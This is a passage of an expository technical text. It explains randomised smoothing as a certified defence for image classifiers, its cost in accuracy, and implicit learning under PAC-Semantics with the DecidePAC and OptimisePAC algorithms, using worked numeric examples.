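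Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact guarantee it supports. The procedure is simple:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

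R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of length 0.64 could alter one pixel by 163 of 255 grey levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each.

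The proof for two answers, A and B, looks for the network that would be easiest to fool:

1. Suppose A gets at least a share p_A of the votes at the original input, and an attacker moves the input by a distance r in some direction.
2. Of all the networks with that share, the one that loses the most votes answers B wherever the move raises the probability of a noisy copy the most. Those points lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input.
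3. The move brings the input closer to this boundary by r, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
4. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is R in the case of two answers.

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the share stays at or above 75% after a move of 0.3, but a move of 0.64 can lower it to 50%. Vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because a network with the boundary in step 2 changes its answer just beyond R.

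The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues report that exact methods for deciding whether a harmful change exists had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes).

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the user has to estimate them by sampling. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for A, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share above 88.1% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the true share could be as low as 99.93%, which limits the radius to 1.6. Each of these certificates takes 10,000 runs of the network.

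### The cost in accuracy

Smoothing also makes the network less accurate, because noise hides detail the network needs. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. In the table, certified accuracy is the approximate share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same within the given radius. The last row gives the same network's ordinary accuracy.

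| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

The best ordinary network that Recht and colleagues tested in the same year reached 82.9% accuracy. A user who wanted a certificate at radius 0.5 therefore gave up about 16 points of accuracy and still had no certificate for about half of the images.

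Later work has reduced the loss by removing the noise before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) traces this approach to Salman and colleagues, who put a denoiser in front of the classifier in 2020, and Carlini and colleagues, who used ready-made diffusion models in 2023. Diffusion models are well suited to the task because they generate images by removing noise step by step. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

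*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that denoising images with a diffusion model makes them differ from the classifier's training images, because the model misestimates the noise it removes. Training the classifier to be robust to this shift raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the paper, these were the best results at the time.

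Ordinary and certified accuracy still trade off against each other. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and compared one vote with five votes inside its denoising procedure. Five votes gave higher certified accuracy but lower accuracy on unaltered images. Voting strengthens whichever answer is already ahead, which mainly helps with easy images.

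The shape of the certified region is also restrictive. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only a round region, with the same limit on change in every direction. Brightening every pixel of a 1024 × 1024 X-ray by one grey level is a change of length 4.0, far outside a radius of 0.64, although no radiologist would notice it. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which would allow larger radii, but a scanner with different settings can change an image by much more than one grey level.

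Like the voting certificate against poisoned training data, a certified radius shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it depends on the test labels being correct.

### Missing values

Smoothing requires a complete input, but real records often have gaps. Diochnos recalls Rubin's standard division of missing data into three kinds. For example, a result lost because a test tube broke is missing completely at random. If doctors order a test less often for young patients and the record gives every patient's age, the absent results are missing at random. If heavy drinkers refuse to answer a question about alcohol, their answers are missing not at random.

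A common heuristic is to fill each gap with a plausible value, such as the average of the recorded ones. This can be harmless when values are missing by accident, for example because a test tube broke. But if heavy drinkers skip a survey question about alcohol, the average of the recorded answers is too low, and filling the gaps with it makes the heaviest drinkers look moderate. Researchers can't tell how large this error is from the recorded answers alone.

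A different approach is to leave missing values unfilled and deduce what follows from the values that are present. This requires a logic that tolerates exceptions, since few statements hold for every patient. Valiant proposed one in 2000, now called PAC-Semantics. A statement is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε for a case drawn from D. For instance, "a patient with pneumonia has a fever" is 0.95-valid at a hospital if it is false for at most 5% of patients.

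Under this definition, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so if only 4% of patients have pneumonia, "a patient with pneumonia has a fever" is 0.96-valid even if none of those with pneumonia has a fever. Exceptions also add up, so a conclusion that relies on two 0.95-valid statements may fail for up to 10% of patients, and one that relies on twenty has no guarantee.

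### Why explicit rules are hard to learn

Learning a set of rules from the data and then reasoning with them in this logic is probably infeasible, even for simple rules. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Real data seldom fit any rule perfectly, so the learner needs a form of agnostic learning. An efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient PAC learner for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a much richer class. Each DNF formula is an "or" of conjunctions, such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache". Current evidence suggests that no efficient algorithm can learn such formulas.

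An agnostic learner for conjunctions could also be used to learn DNF formulas. If a DNF formula has s conjunctions, at least one of them is true for at least 1/s of the positive examples and for none of the negative ones. When the two classes are equally common, that conjunction predicts the label slightly better than guessing. An agnostic learner would find a rule almost as good, and boosting could combine the votes of many such rules into an accurate prediction.

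Khardon and Roth (1997) and Juba (2013) observed that a user who only wants an answer to a particular question doesn't need the rules. Their alternative, implicit learning, checks a given question against each example in turn, which is as hard as ordinary logical reasoning. This is still too hard in the worst case for unrestricted propositional logic, unless P = NP, but implicit learning is fast for restricted languages that have fast reasoning methods.

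### Checking a query against imprecise readings

In earlier versions of implicit learning, a value was either known exactly or missing. Rader and colleagues extended the method to imprecise values by writing every reading as an interval. A heart rate might be between 88 and 96, for example, and a missing value is an interval without limits. Their language is linear arithmetic, which consists of statements about sums and multiples of numbers.

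They illustrate the method with a fitness watch that calculates

stress = heart rate − 5 × (oxygen − 90),

where the heart rate is in beats per minute and oxygen is the percentage saturation of the blood. The watch's background knowledge contains this formula and two limits, a heart rate between 40 and 200 and an oxygen level between 90% and 100%. The query is whether stress exceeds 50. The background knowledge can't answer it, because both answers are possible within the limits.

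The algorithm, DecidePAC, uses the sensor readings to decide:

1. For each reading, look for values that fit the intervals and the background knowledge but make the query false. If there are none, the reading entails the query.
2. Count the readings that fail to entail the query.
3. Reject the query if more than a fraction ε of the readings fail. Otherwise, accept it.

(The printed pseudocode has the test in step 2 the wrong way round, but the paper's text and proof count the failures.)

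The watch receives three readings. The first entails the query. The second does not, because it allows a heart rate of 92 with an oxygen level of 99%, which gives a stress level of 47. The third has no oxygen value but still entails the query because its heart rate is high enough. At the highest possible oxygen level, stress is the heart rate minus 50, so any heart rate above 100 is sufficient. With ε = 0.4, one failure in three is acceptable, so the watch accepts the query.

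### The guarantee for implicit learning

Three readings illustrate the steps but are too few for a guarantee. The theorem of Rader and colleagues requires

m = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²)

independent readings, where γ is a margin for sampling error. For γ = δ = 0.05, this is about 600. With probability at least 1 − δ, DecidePAC then behaves as follows:

- It rejects the query if the statement "if the background knowledge is true, so is the query" is not (1 − ε − γ)-valid.
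- It accepts the query if some additional fact would, together with the background knowledge, prove it, and if the readings confirm that fact with probability at least 1 − ε + γ.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. The watch will almost certainly reject the query if the query is true less than 85% of the time. The fact "the heart rate is above 100" would prove the query, so the watch will almost certainly accept if at least 95% of readings confirm that fact. Between these cases, it may accept or reject. The learning is implicit because the watch benefits from the fact about the heart rate without writing it down or searching for it.

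The proof is short. If the query is false at some moment when the background knowledge is true, that reading's intervals contain the true values, so the reading can't entail the query and counts as a failure. If a reading confirms the additional fact, it entails the query and doesn't count as a failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of failures in the sample is unlikely to differ from the true probability of failure by more than γ.

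The number of readings needed doesn't depend on the number of variables or possible rules, because the algorithm estimates one frequency for one query, much as a test set estimates the error of one finished rule. As with a test set, reuse requires more data. Testing 100 unrelated queries on the same readings with the same overall confidence would take about 1,520 readings instead of 600.

The first half of the guarantee holds regardless of why a value is missing, because the proof requires only that each interval contain the true value, and an interval without limits always does. Refusals by heavy drinkers therefore can't make DecidePAC accept a query that is too often false, but they can make it reject one that is true. Suppose a wearer's heart rate is always 105, but the watch records it as 95 to 115 and loses every oxygen value. Then no reading entails the query, although stress is always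 at least 55.

Intervals also show how far each reading may be from the truth, which the learner didn't know in the example of fever and cough. There, two perfect-looking records agreed with the diagnosis equally often, and nothing showed which one was faulty. Intervals that are too narrow no longer protect against errors in the readings, and if they miss the true value in 5% of readings, they can lower the guaranteed validity by 5 percentage points.

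A reading that contradicts the background knowledge can cause a less obvious failure. Suppose a wearer is on a high mountain and the watch reads an oxygen level between 84% and 86%. The background knowledge sets a lower limit of 90%, so no values fit both, and step 1 counts the reading as entailing both the query and its opposite. The theorem remains true because it assumes the background knowledge holds, but the watch's answer is worthless for that wearer. A developer could prevent this by first checking whether each reading is consistent with the background knowledge.

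As with a test set, the readings must be independent and come from the same distribution as readings at the times the user cares about. Heart rates measured a second apart are not independent, and a guarantee based on a week of readings taken at rest does not cover a marathon, when heart rates are distributed differently.

### A comparison with explicit learning

Rader and colleagues also wrote what they describe as the first implementation of PAC-Semantics. They tested it on linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to limits that are all linear inequalities. In their experiments, the limits were unknown, and the programs were given only examples of points that satisfied or violated them.

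The implicit method, OptimisePAC, runs DecidePAC on a series of queries of the form "is the quantity always at least b?" It doubles b until the answer changes, then halves the remaining range 60 times. One sample is enough for the whole series because the queries are nested, so an example that supports "at least 30" also supports "at least 29". These queries have a VC dimension of at most 1, so the number of examples needed is still of order ln(1/δ)/γ².

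The explicit method was IncaLP, which Schede, Kolb and Teso published in 2019. It learns a set of inequalities from the examples, and a standard solver then finds the best value the inequalities allow. Rader and colleagues ran both methods on four problems with 50 to 500 examples, half of which satisfied the limits. They used clean data, data with one of two levels of Gaussian noise, and data in which 1% of the examples were outliers (points with the wrong label). The table shows how often IncaLP failed to find any set of inequalities.

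| Problem | Variables | Clean data | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 | 1% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 6 | 0% | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Police | 5 | 5% | 56% | 79% | 53% |
| Simplex | 2–4 | 0% | 73% | 89% | 86% |
| Cube | 2–4 | 0% | 75% | 93% | 83% |

The noisy results for the pollution problem are the most reliable because those runs had no time limit. Each of those figures comes from 120 runs. The noisy runs on the other problems stopped after 30 minutes, so some that failed might have succeeded with more time. More time wouldn't always have helped, since one run on the police problem took more than five hours and found nothing.

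OptimisePAC always returned an answer, but it was sometimes less accurate than IncaLP's. The lowest achievable value in the pollution problem is 32.15. On noisy data, when IncaLP found a model, its estimate was closer to this value but nearly always below it, so no permitted plan could achieve it. OptimisePAC's estimates were too high but achievable. Rader and colleagues made OptimisePAC pessimistic on purpose, which suits a planner who needs an achievable target better than one who wants the most accurate estimate of the optimum.

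On clean data for the simplex problem, OptimisePAC gave similarly good estimates in much less time, and its advantage grew with the number of examples and variables. One would expect this from the theory, since the implicit method does not build a model.

The comparison on noisy data gives OptimisePAC an advantage, because Rader and colleagues set the width of its intervals from the amount of noise they had added, so that about 95% of the intervals covered the true value. A user with real sensors would have to get that width from the manufacturer or from calibration. The problems were also small, with at most six variables, whereas even the clinic in the earlier examples records 20 findings.

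Rader and colleagues caution that OptimisePAC does not replace IncaLP, because it produces no model. A hospital that used it could ask whether a given statement holds for at least 90% of its patients, but it would have to keep the readings and process them again for every new question. Its doctors would also have no set of rules to inspect or correct.
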